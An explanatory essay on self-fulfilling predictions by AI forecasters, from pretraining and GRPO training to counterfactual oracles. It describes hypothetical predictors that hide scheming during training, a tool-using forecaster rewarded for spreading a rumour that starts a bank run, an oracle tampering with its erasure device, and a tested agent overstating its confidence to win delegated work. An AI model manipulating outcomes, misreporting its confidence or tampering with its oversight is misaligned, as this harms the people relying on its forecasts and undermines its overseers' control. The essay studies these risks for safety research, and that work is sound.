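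Byrnes was more worried about cases where the system's answer determines what it is trained on next. Suppose people ask it to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is", then immediately train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. Articles on pyrite tend to be confusing, while those on hematite tend to be clear. A system that judges whole stories by their coherence might answer "hematite" partly because that answer leads to clear articles, which make a more plausible continuation.

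A commenter called interstice replied that this would be a mistake in probability. Given the answer "pyrite", some article on pyrite must follow, so the probabilities of all the possible articles $a$ add up to one:

$$\sum_a P(\text{pyrite},a) = P(\text{pyrite})\sum_a P(a\mid\text{pyrite}) = P(\text{pyrite}).$$

Expecting one of these articles does not change the probability of "pyrite", however strange the articles are. Suppose the system gives pyrite 60%, spread evenly over 500 possible articles, and hematite 40%, with only one possible article. The hematite story is then the most probable complete story, at 40%, against 0.12% for each pyrite story. A program that searches for the most probable story therefore answers "hematite", just as the beam search in Maxwell's discussion favoured the more predictable bank, while a program that samples one token at a time answers "pyrite" 60% of the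 time.

GPT-style training teaches a network to predict each word from the text before it. If the word "pyrite" was easy to predict but the article text that followed was hard to predict, the adjustments mostly change how the network predicts that later text. They don't teach it to avoid "pyrite".

Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that every practical system would follow it. A system might assign a high probability to pyrite and a low one to a confusing article, and then learn that pyrite leads to a confusing article. It should then assign a high probability to the article, but it might instead lower its estimate for pyrite, as people do when they reject a premise because they dislike the conclusion. By 2021 he regarded this as another reasoning error that a capable system would probably learn to avoid.

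His other example is closer to manipulation. The system is completing "Today, the EU passed a law", and it could write a plea for help that would persuade someone to feed it an endless run of zeros. The plea would be a bad prediction, but every zero after it would be easy to predict. Interstice answered that gradient descent does not trade a worse prediction now for easier ones later. Where the plea would begin, the actual document has a word like "about". If a network moves a tenth of its probability from the plausible words to the plea, its loss there rises by 0.105 nats, and the update pushes the plea's probability back down. Because the corpus is fixed, the zeros never follow to offset that loss.

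Byrnes replied that he wasn't assuming any reward for the plea. He had made the same gradient argument a few weeks earlier, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. He now worried that several habits rewarded by gradient descent, such as looking for patterns everywhere and choosing an overall context that makes the coming text plausible, might combine to produce manipulation as a side effect. Another commenter thought a system might well look ahead while searching for explanations of the text so far, but wasn't convinced that this would encourage strategic behaviour. Byrnes left it as a homework problem whether transformer models ever do this, and under what conditions.

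### Repetition

When a trained model generates text, it reads its own earlier tokens instead of a human author's, so one output can make a later output more likely. The simplest case is repetition. Real documents contain refrains, lists and repeated headings, so a sentence that has appeared twice in a document is much more likely to appear again. Suppose the chance of another repeat is 60% after two appearances and 80% after three. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will repeat the sentence forever. One that samples according to the probabilities has a 40% chance of stopping after the second appearance and, if it continues, a 20% chance of stopping after the third.

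These predictions do fulfil themselves, but during generation nothing scores the tokens against a label, and the parameters don't change. The model applies a pattern that was accurate for human documents to a document it is writing itself. Interstice pointed to research on GPT-2 in which always choosing the likeliest text gave degenerate results and sampling reduced the problem, which suggests that the method of choosing tokens causes much of the degeneration.

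A more worrying possibility is that a model acquires the goal of a low loss on whatever text it is reading, and keeps that goal while generating. Such a model could achieve almost no loss without causing a bank run, by writing the same word over and over and assigning it a probability close to 100% each time. GPT-style models that sample from their own probabilities generally write varied text, which is some evidence against that goal. It is much weaker evidence on whether a model has the goal of making its statements about banks come true.

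### When readers can react

Once people publish the finished model's answers, those answers can affect the outcomes. For the bank whose chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast, a model that learned from the passages above forecasts 30%. If newspapers print this, the real chance becomes 38%. The honest fixed point is 50%, and a forecaster who steers the outcome would announce about 84%. The model's forecast matches neither because it describes banks whose depositors never saw it. If the developers have stopped training the model, its forecast will stay at 30% however many of the banks fail.

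A model trained on a fixed corpus can lead to better or worse results than a forecaster that takes its influence into account. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A model trained on records from before this policy would predict 90%. The patients would then get the extra care and four out of five would live, so the prediction would score badly. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, but then the patients don't get the extra care and nine out of ten die.

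On the old records, a prediction of 70% has an average loss of 0.441 nats, compared with 0.325 for a prediction of 90%, so training on them does not favour 70%. If a model trained on those records predicted 70% once doctors were acting on its answers, something other than the score must have caused it.

Hudson lists four pathways by which it might arise even though nobody runs a gradient through a prediction's effect on the outcome:

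- The model searches over possible predictions and picks one by its expected score, because the developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent, such as population-based training or economic competition, favours models that influence outcomes.
- A model that trained only on historical data generalizes to an environment where it can influence the outcome.
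- Developers create powerful models by a process that doesn't use gradients at all.

While the corpus is fixed, selection and gradient-free methods cannot favor self-fulfilling predictions, because a prediction cannot change the text it is scored against. Economic competition can still favor them once customers compare rival forecasts with live events. The other possible causes are search and generalization, and an oracle that steers events toward its predictions would probably need both. It would have to choose answers by how well they would score, and keep doing so in a setting where its answers affect the score.

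Byrnes thought in 2019 that developers could stop a predictor from learning by experience that its answers affect what it sees next, for instance by rolling the network back to an earlier state after each answer. He thought it would be much harder to stop the predictor from working this out, because a broad corpus describes AI systems and how people use them, and removing all of this information was "utterly impossible". So a model that never influenced a reader during training can still have learned from the corpus that published forecasts can cause bank runs.

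### Whether accuracy would become a goal

Some AI safety writers expect a sufficiently capable predictor to use that knowledge to manipulate what it predicts. Their argument starts with a predictor that actually aims to maximize the accuracy of its forecasts of what a camera will show. Its best plan is to seize the camera, feed it a blank image forever and keep anyone from interfering. One reply is that developers would never specify such an aim. They would instead fit a network to recorded images without acting on its outputs during training, so manipulation would never have helped the network.

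A capable predictor constantly makes choices about its own thinking, such as which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop and answer. Training has shaped all of these choices to serve accuracy. If the predictor later gains new abilities, or is used where its answers have effects, it might naturally use these new means to serve accuracy too. Training never penalized it for manipulating readers, because there were no readers during training. Proponents of this argument grant that the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, but they offer it as a default assumption until someone gives a good reason to expect otherwise.

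In a forum exchange about this argument, a critic objected that it assumes a perfect schemer already confined in a box. Gradient descent would have to build the schemer gradually, from versions that only partly worked. An imperfect schemer would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give an answer meant to influence the world. On a fixed corpus, that answer would only score worse. For example, if the schemer said 90% where 70% was right, it would lose 0.154 nats, and the update would weaken whatever had produced the answer. The defender replied that a predictor not capable enough to scheme behaves exactly like a harmless one, and that by the time it is capable enough, it may also be able to hide its scheming during training.

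The critic answered that training would also leave a great many other networks unchanged. One predicts perfectly in training and crashes with a software error as soon as it is deployed. Another does the same in training but displays a picture of a paperclip when deployed. These networks fit the training data as well as the schemer does, and nobody expects to get either. Someone who expects the schemer has to explain why training would produce it rather than one of the others.

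The two also disagreed about what training on a model's own effects would select for. The critic proposed measuring a predictor by its shortfall, which is its loss on the data it brings about minus the lowest loss any predictor could have had on the same data. For a single probability under a proper score, this is the divergence penalty described earlier, which is zero at any fixed point, so a predictor gains nothing by making the world easier to predict. The defender pointed out that a predictor could also reach zero shortfall by filling its input with pure noise, since no rival could then do better. The critic replied that training wouldn't settle there. As long as a little pattern remained in the noise, each update would reinforce learning that pattern but not adding more noise, so the predictor would move away from pure noise.

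The defender also suggested that a predictor might seize extra computing power and outperform every predictor it was being compared with. The critic replied that the others would have access to the same computing power. The exchange ended with neither side persuaded. But the defender had been talking about offline training, where the data don't depend on the model. In that setting, the shortfall measure matters less than what a capable predictor does when people first start reading its predictions.

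The critic makes a good point about false alarms from imperfect schemers. The point is weaker against a network that acts only on evidence the corpus can't supply, such as detailed news from after the training data end, because that network might never raise a false alarm during training. But then training would never have rewarded the habit or given the network practice at it, so it is harder to see how a competent version would develop.

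In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of processing inside the network. A step is "within-universe" if it happens for reasons internal to the calculation, and it would happen in the same way if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A step "breaks the fourth wall" if it happens partly because of its expected effects on the outside world.

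On this view, a predictor may well contain an inner optimizer. It might try several readings of an ambiguous sentence, score them by some internal test and keep the best one. If the test is poor, the network guesses poorly until training corrects it, but this harms no one. This is a fair answer to the step about generality, because a network can make thousands of goal-directed choices about its own calculations without aiming any of them at a depositor.

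Byrnes calls a behaviour "incentivized" if a network that does a little of it scores better than one that does none, and doing more of it scores better still. Fourth-wall-breaking fails this test on text that is already written, because even a little of it doesn't improve the score. In the comments, Evan Hubinger replied that his main reason for expecting deceptive networks was that they might be simpler than honest networks with the same performance, not that training would reward deception. He had made the same argument from simplicity against Maxwell.

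Byrnes found this plausible for a robot, which has to plan in the real world to do its job. He argued that a text predictor doesn't have to, and that a network unable to plan in the world would predict text just as well as one that can, and would be simpler. He then raised an objection: perhaps planning isn't an extra component, but comes automatically with the ability to model the world and search over strategies. Hubinger said that this was basically his objection. Byrnes thought he disagreed, but wasn't very certain, and the exchange ended there.

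Hubinger seems to be right on that narrow point. A large corpus contains many examples of people making plans, and predicting how a competent plan continues takes some ability to plan. It doesn't follow that the network would use that ability to choose its own outputs. Another commenter noted that a good text predictor must also learn about security exploits and AI safety arguments, including the ones in that discussion. Byrnes answered that it could predict what people write about such things while still treating the world as something it observes from outside. The disagreement is over how much more it would take for a network that models plans to have one of its own, and neither of them offered a measurement.

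One commenter thought GPT-3 had no reason to act like Predict-O-Matic, but made an exception for the characters it simulates. A model that continues a story about a scheming oracle may give the forecast that such an oracle would give. The model would produce this forecast by predicting text correctly, but the forecast could start a real bank run if somebody published it.

These arguments all concern a network trained only to predict its corpus, and people now rarely consult such a network. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that are penalized for departing from a purely predictive "base policy". The fixed labels protect the base policy, but the reward that moves the finished model away from it is a separate source of incentives.

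## Loops added after pretraining

A model trained only on fixed text can still become part of a feedback loop later. Its answers may be used to train the next model, its developers may reward it for forecasts that come true, and people may act on its predictions. Each of these lets a prediction affect the outcome it describes. Whether they also give the model an incentive to steer outcomes depends on what training reinforces when a prediction comes true.

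### Recycled text

Suppose newspapers print the pretrained model's 30% forecast, which raises the real chance of failure to 38%, as before. Reporters write about the banks that fail, and a year later a developer trains a new model on their reports. The new model forecasts 38%. If newspapers keep printing the forecasts and developers keep retraining on the results, the next two models forecast 42.8% and 45.7%. The forecasts approach 50%, the honest fixed point for these banks. Each training run is offline, but the series behaves like online training with a year between updates.

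Developers usually keep old text as well, which can stop the loop short. Suppose half the reports in each new corpus date from before anyone published forecasts, and the model can't tell old reports from new ones. Then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5\,(0.2 + 0.6\,p_t) = 0.25 + 0.3\,p_t.$$

The forecasts settle at 35.7%, while the real chance of failure is 41.4%. Further retraining doesn't close this gap, because the old reports keep the forecast too low.

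The first model's training ended before newspapers printed its forecast. If a forecast of 84% had made the banks' fates more certain, the second model would have had easier text to predict, but the first model's loss would have stayed the same. Even if the developer starts the second run from the first model's parameters, gradient descent fits them to the new reports regardless of what caused the reported events. Recycled text can therefore pull forecasts towards a fixed point, but pretraining on it doesn't reward a model for searching for the fixed point that scores best.

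A model's writing can still influence its successor, which learns to predict the forecasts in its training corpus. People may also quote successful forecasts more often than failed ones. If a forecast counts as a success when it gave more than 50% to the actual outcome, then for these banks a forecaster who always announces 84% succeeds about 70% of the time, while one who always announces the honest 50% never succeeds. A corpus that kept only the successes would therefore teach the next model to exaggerate. This selection by readers is similar to a company keeping the forecaster with the best record. The strength of the effect in real corpora is an open question.

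A prediction can also change the records used for training without changing the events they describe. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) discusses software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to the predicted areas, and the patrols record more crime there, even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. The earlier predictions would look correct in those records, so a model trained on them would get no error signal to correct it.

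Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse a related problem, in which the people in the training sample react differently from everyone else. In the worst case, the sample "deceptively" fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. For example, an app's existing users might behave as it predicted while the wider public does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but also find that retraining on distorted samples can sometimes improve the guarantees about how well a model will generalize.

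### Text about AI in the training data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) studies a different effect with a similar name, "self-fulfilling misalignment", a term it takes from Alex Turner. Here the predictions come from people rather than the model. The idea is that if people write a lot about AI systems that deceive their developers or resist being shut down, models trained on that text become more likely to behave in those ways.

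The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. They varied only the text about AI. One model got the ordinary data. For another, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the web text. Two more got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and chose badly for one model and well for the other.

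They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios held back |
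|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% could partly reflect models that had no clear tendency. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain that way. It also carried over to the held-back scenarios, while the increase from documents about misaligned AI did not.

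The researchers next gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, but some other ways of adding those documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment.

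Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per condition, and their models are far smaller than leading ones. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. There is good evidence that text about AI can influence how a model portrays an AI assistant, and it is stronger for beneficial influence than for harmful influence.

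None of this involves a steering incentive. The documents don't change during training, and no model scores better because an AI system later behaves as described. The result makes Bunthut's paperclip example a little less far-fetched. But the scenarios covered topics such as deception and power-seeking, so the result doesn't show whether stories about manipulative oracles would change a model's forecasts about banks.

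### A reward for the whole answer

In pretraining, the actual next token provides a correct answer at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, perhaps several paragraphs of reasoning that end in a probability, and receives a single reward for it. There is no label for each word. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples $K$ answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

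$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j.$$

Training then makes the tokens of an above-average answer more likely and those of a below-average one less likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies this to every token, including the reasoning. The reward is the logarithmic score, but the program doesn't calculate how the score would have changed with a slightly different probability. It reinforces whatever the model wrote in the answers that scored well. If an answer scored well because it frightened depositors, training could reinforce that too, provided the outcome was still open when the model answered.

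Researchers have mostly trained forecasting models on events that had already happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 historical questions, 90,000 of them synthetic, each with news articles from before the prediction date. Turtel and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions and knew every outcome before training began. A separate model looked up the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. On questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the trained model's average Brier penalty fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The researchers did not test feedback loops after deployment.

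Newer systems look more interactive because the model does its own research. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on news events. The model searched an archive limited to articles available by the forecast date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 2,113 Polymarket questions and web search. They put three layers of filters between the model and the web to keep it from looking up the answers. The model can't improve its training score by steering events, because a forecast made in training can't affect an event that is already over.

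Ye and colleagues also had their model forecast each event on several dates, and in one version it carried notes from one date to the next. Each forecast was credited only with its own score, so training didn't explicitly reward the model for writing notes that improved later forecasts. This keeps the training close to myopic for now, but they leave adding that kind of credit to future work.

### Training on tomorrow's events

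*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on questions about events that hadn't happened yet. At 8 p.m. each day, the system gave a model up to 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. The model searched the web and answered each question four times. At 8:30 the following evening, the system fetched the outcomes, graded the answers with the Brier score and updated the model. Over eight days of training, accuracy and calibration generally improved in the three models tested, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

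These outcomes had not yet occurred when the models answered, so the models could in principle have steered them. But search was their only tool, and the system kept their forecasts for scoring instead of publishing them. Even a published forecast could not plausibly have changed the weather in Dallas. The response function was therefore close to flat even though the training was live, so the improvement doesn't show whether these models would steer outcomes if they could.

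GRPO would also weaken the reward for steering if newspapers did publish the forecasts. In the bank example, the chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. If newspapers publish answers of 70% and 84% about two separate banks of this kind, 84% gets the better average logarithmic score. But GRPO scores both answers on the same bank's outcome. If newspapers publish 84%, the real chance of failure is 70.4%, and the 70% answer averages −0.607 while the 84% answer averages −0.665. If they publish 70% instead, the 70% answer still does better, averaging −0.679 against −0.804.

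The published forecast makes the outcome easier to predict for the whole group, so subtracting the group's average removes most of the advantage. With the Brier score, a straight-line response like this one, and newspapers publishing one of the answers at random, the average forecast moves towards 50%, as it would under ordinary gradient descent. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes therefore doesn't always reward steering, but it does when each answer produces its own outcome or when the program compares an answer with results from other banks.

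A further step in standard GRPO can distort forecasts that influence nothing. It divides each difference $A_i$ by the spread of rewards in the group. Ye and colleagues show that this gives some outcomes more weight than others, because the rewards may be more spread out when one outcome occurs than when another does. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's answers cluster tightly around 70%. Under the Brier score with large groups, the division pushes the answers towards

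$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2} \approx 84\%.$$

In the experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top prediction was right. An exaggerated forecast is therefore not enough to show that a model is steering, since a faulty training formula may have caused it.

Training on past events still leaves what Hudson called generalization possible, and written reasoning makes it easier in one respect. A model that writes paragraphs before answering could list candidate forecasts, estimate how readers would react to each, and choose the one that would score best. A network has little room to do this while computing a single token. As in pretraining, questions about the past would neither reward this behavior nor reliably remove it.

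### Published forecasts and their readers

Some of the best evidence that predictions can change outcomes comes from a 1960s school experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, which King and Mertens recount. The researchers told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had picked the names at random, about a fifth of the children. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. Because the selection was random, the researchers attributed the difference to the teachers' expectations. A later review cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.

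Nuño Sempere's 2020 collection, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, includes public forecasts, where cause and effect are harder to establish. In 2014, a widely noticed forecast put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 without intervention. The forecast may have helped prompt the international response that prevented this. Sempere also considers it plausible that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 reduced turnout and contributed to her defeat. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later acknowledged that assuming Clinton would win had been a factor in his decision to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into her emails.

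If these accounts are right, reactions to the forecasts made them less accurate. A forecaster who wanted a good score would have had to anticipate those reactions, and nothing suggests that the forecasters chose their numbers to score well.

Some people tried to manipulate predictions when money or prizes depended on them. In 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. The pollster denied that it had aimed to move the market. Kid Rock shared the result and said he would take a "hard look" at running. In a contest to predict which scientific papers would replicate, the organizers found a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the survey responses in one round.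 A commenter also reported at least one case of manipulation on Metaculus, where some questions resolve partly according to users' own predictions.

Sempere had fewer examples of predictors making the world easier to predict. In one, the state introduced permanent surnames, which helped officials tax and conscript people whose names had previously changed with age or setting. Sempere asked readers for more examples, and a commenter suggested the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. By this account, publishing the formula brought market prices closer to its predictions. Traders could profit when prices departed from the formula, which helped the prices converge.

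A forecast can have such effects only if someone relies on it, but the forecaster doesn't need exceptional skill. King and Mertens note that people may rely on a forecast because of the forecaster's reputation, because their job requires it or because no other forecast is available. A lender's software may also act on a credit score automatically, whether or not anyone has judged the score credible.

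In 2026, market prices are hard for AI forecasters to beat on public events. Afifi and colleagues tested their trained model and four well-known models on 265 questions whose market prices still indicated uncertainty. Without access to prices, the trained model had an average Brier penalty of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. With access to prices, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Newer models may do better, but this result gives traders who can already see the price little reason to change their minds when an AI system publishes a forecast.

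The slope of 0.6 in the bank example is therefore probably much too steep for a well-covered election or interest-rate decision. With a slope of 0.05, the report with the best expected logarithmic score on a yes-or-no question would differ from the real chance by at most about one percentage point. A small bank with no prediction market is more worrying. If its depositors all ask the same assistant, they may all get the same alarming answer, with no better-known forecast to compare it with.

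*From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that forecasts generated or amplified by AI could sway decision-makers, markets and public sentiment. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that predictive systems that shape outcomes place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid far less attention to these systems than to bias. Both warnings apply even if a model has no incentive to steer outcomes. For example, a credit score that causes a default harms the borrower even if the model was only fitting old data.

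### Forecasters that can act

A model with tools may be able to make its forecast come true without persuading anyone to believe it. Suppose a forecaster trained with GRPO on live outcomes can post messages online. In one of four sampled answers, it spreads a rumour that starts a bank run, then forecasts a 98% chance that the bank will fail. The other three answers contain no sign of the rumour and forecast 30%. When the bank fails, those three each get a logarithmic score of −1.20. The answer that started the run gets −0.02, which is 0.89 above the group's average. Training then makes both the rumour and the confident forecast more likely.

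Comparing answers about the same bank doesn't help here, because only one of them could be based on knowledge that a run was coming. The economist in the Predict-O-Matic parable described this opportunity, where the largest gains come from causing events that rivals consider unlikely. Sempere compares it to insider trading, which is illegal partly because a chief executive could otherwise bet against their own company and ruin it.

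The forecasters described above had tools for searching, reading and calculating, but none for posting messages or placing bets. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports a profit of $52 on Polymarket questions, but its bets were simulated, so they couldn't move a price. Even if a model had tools that could affect events, reinforcement learning could only strengthen strategies that the model tried. A model might try to influence the outcome it is predicting, either by chance or because its training corpus included text about market manipulation.

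### Tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether language models prefer self-fulfilling answers, by changing which of two such answers scores better.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) tests a related case. An agent based on a language model was told its true chance of succeeding at each task and chose how confident to appear to a user, who decided whether to delegate the task. The agent earned a fee for delegated work but risked its reputation. On hard tasks, where its true confidence was low, it reported high confidence 56% of the time. Where it should always have done so according to the theory, it did so about 72% of the time. It held back partly because it expected users to act on a confident report only 68% of the time, when in fact they always did.

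A language model can misreport a probability to influence someone's decision when the payoffs favour doing so, although this one was wrong about its audience. Exaggerating brought in fees and affected who did the task, but it didn't change the agent's chance of succeeding, so it didn't make any prediction come true.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson trained models in a toy environment where manipulative predictions could earn a better score, and some learned to make them. This incentive is closer to the relevant one, but the experiments don't show whether a pretrained language model would learn the same behaviour if rewarded for accurate forecasts.

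A simple experiment could use the model's own behaviour in place of the bank. Researchers could ask a model to forecast which of two harmless options it will choose later, show it the forecast before it chooses, and reward accurate forecasts of one option more than accurate forecasts of the other. They would also need a comparison group in which the model never sees its forecast, to distinguish steering from the ordinary changes in behaviour that Blandfort and Pawar found after this kind of training.

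## Counterfactual oracles

A forecast that nobody reads can't cause a bank run, so scoring it can't reward the oracle for causing one. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier written about oracles with Bostrom and Sandberg, based the counterfactual oracle on this observation. It answers every question but is scored only on the answers that nobody reads.

### Scoring the hidden answers

Suppose a regulator asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month. The oracle works out an answer and stores it on a sealed computer. A random device then triggers an erasure event with a probability of, say, 1%. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a fixed reward that doesn't depend on its answer, and the regulator reads the answer only after the operators have shut the oracle down. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. At the end of the month, an automated program compares it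 with what happened to the bank and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

Write $\varepsilon$ for the probability of erasure, $S$ for the score and $c$ for the fixed reward. The oracle's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{erasure}] + (1-\varepsilon)\,c.$$

Take the bank whose chance of failure is $f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$ once depositors have read a forecast of $p$. Suppose that depositors who hear no forecast behave as they would after a forecast of 0%, so the bank has a 20% chance of failing. Under the logarithmic score, the expected reward is then

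$$\varepsilon\,\big[0.2\ln p + 0.8\ln(1-p)\big] + (1-\varepsilon)\,c.$$

The depositors' reactions no longer affect the oracle's expected score. The function $f$ applies only when depositors have read the forecast, and in that case the oracle gets $c$ whatever it answered. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ and adding a constant don't change which report is best, so the oracle should report 20%. When the program scores the answer, 20% averages −0.500, while 84%, which earned the most when the forecast was public, averages −1.501.

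The constant is harmless only if the oracle can't interfere with the random device. The logarithmic score is never above zero, so if $c$ is zero, an oracle that could tamper with the device would prevent erasures. If $c$ were −10, it would cause them. The device also has to be unpredictable. An oracle that could predict erasures could answer honestly only when one was coming and give any answer the rest of the time.

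### A forecast for a bank nobody was warned about

If the regulator keeps the 20% forecast to herself and does nothing about it, it remains correct. If she publishes it, depositors react and the real chance of failure rises to 32%. The oracle correctly gave the chance of failure without a forecast, but that number is 12 points too low once she publishes it. If she knows how depositors react, she can work out the 32%, but publishing that figure instead would raise the chance to 39.2%. She would have to publish the fixed point, 50%, for the forecast to remain correct.

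The published 20% has an expected logarithmic score of about −0.667, which is better than the −0.693 for the honest fixed point and very close to the best score available. This result is specific to the example, in which a low forecast makes the bank safer and therefore easier to predict. But it shows that an oracle can have a suspiciously good record without steering.

Sometimes people need to know what would happen if no prediction were announced. In Hudson's intensive care unit, for example, a counterfactual oracle would announce the 90% risk that patients face without extra care, assuming that patients with no prediction don't get extra care. Doctors need that warning, even though acting on it makes the forecast look wrong.

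Armstrong ran a contest for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual design had the oracle tell people what they would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. For example, the operators could promise that, after an erasure, a research team will spend three months on a problem and the program will score the hidden answer by how closely it matches the team's report. If there is no erasure, the operators read a prediction of the report, and the team doesn't have to write it. At a 1% erasure rate, the team does the work about once for every hundred questions. The difference between the worlds with and without an erasure causes no error here, because the users want to know what the team would have written.

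### The price in data

With a 1% erasure rate, the oracle gets one scored outcome per hundred questions on average. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model on 5,120 questions, and collecting that many scored outcomes through erasures would take about 512,000 questions. A regulator who asked one question a day would need more than 270 years to collect 1,000 scored outcomes, and would have a 37% chance of collecting none in the first hundred days. Raising the rate to 10% would yield ten times as many scored outcomes, but the regulator would lose one answer in ten.

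The fixed reward can make learning harder still. Suppose the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty and the fixed reward is zero. A forecast of 20% then earns 0.84 on average when scored, and a forecast of 84% earns 0.43. If a learner adds up rewards, an 84% forecast scored in two erasures will have a slightly higher total than a 20% forecast scored in one. In a discussion of the design, one critic thought these uninformative zeros could mislead a learner so badly that it never learned anything. Someone else suggested skipping the update whenever people read the answer, and the critic agreed that this would solve the problem.

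They also agreed that developers could train the oracle mostly on past events, then use erasures to correct for whatever has changed since. This makes the design more practical and a lot like ordinary machine learning.

### Random training episodes

Dai argued that a counterfactual oracle is ordinary machine learning with some precautions. In his reading, an erasure just means that the current question has become a training example. The oracle learns by supervised training on labels it can't influence, and it keeps learning while people use it, from questions chosen at random.

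In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes choosing training examples at random from the cases that a system meets in use, after it has answered them. Developers normally train a system on one collection of data and then deploy it, but the data can become outdated and can contain accidental patterns that don't hold in use. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between training and use, so a system that behaves well in one must behave well in the other. Christiano expects this to be overkill in most cases, and would be surprised if researchers ever really needed a secure cryptographic random number generator to pick their training examples. He values the approach mainly as a solution with reasonably low overhead that would still work for very powerful systems.

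A counterfactual oracle's guarantee covers how the oracle behaves, not whether its answers are right. The oracle gives the bank a 20% chance of failing whether or not an erasure follows, but the bank fails 20% of the time with an erasure and 32% of the time without one. The guarantee is also stronger for repeated behavior than for single events. If an oracle gives one dangerous answer, there is a 99% chance that somebody reads it and the program never scores it, but if it gives a hundred, there is a 63% chance that the program scores at least one.

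### Sequence predictors

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward, or whether a plain sequence predictor would be enough. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would. This version is the closest to a GPT-style model, because the erasure becomes one more symbol in the model's input text.

The predictor receives a history $h_{n-1}$ of past observations and predictions and has to predict the next observation, $o_n$. When an erasure hides its prediction $p_n$, a special symbol $e$ goes into the history. The predictor always gives its best prediction of $o_n$ on the assumption that $e$ comes next, even though it usually doesn't. If no information leaks out, then for any two predictions $p_n$ and $p'_n$,

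$$P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}\,e\,p_n) = P(o_n \mid h_{n-1}\,e\,p'_n).$$

In other words, once an erasure has hidden the prediction, a different prediction would have made no difference to the outcome.

A small leak makes the forecast only slightly inaccurate. Suppose depositors find out about one hidden forecast in ten. The chance of failure after an erasure is then $0.2 + 0.06p$, where $p$ is the reported chance. The report with the best expected logarithmic score is about 19.9%, which makes the real chance 21.2%.

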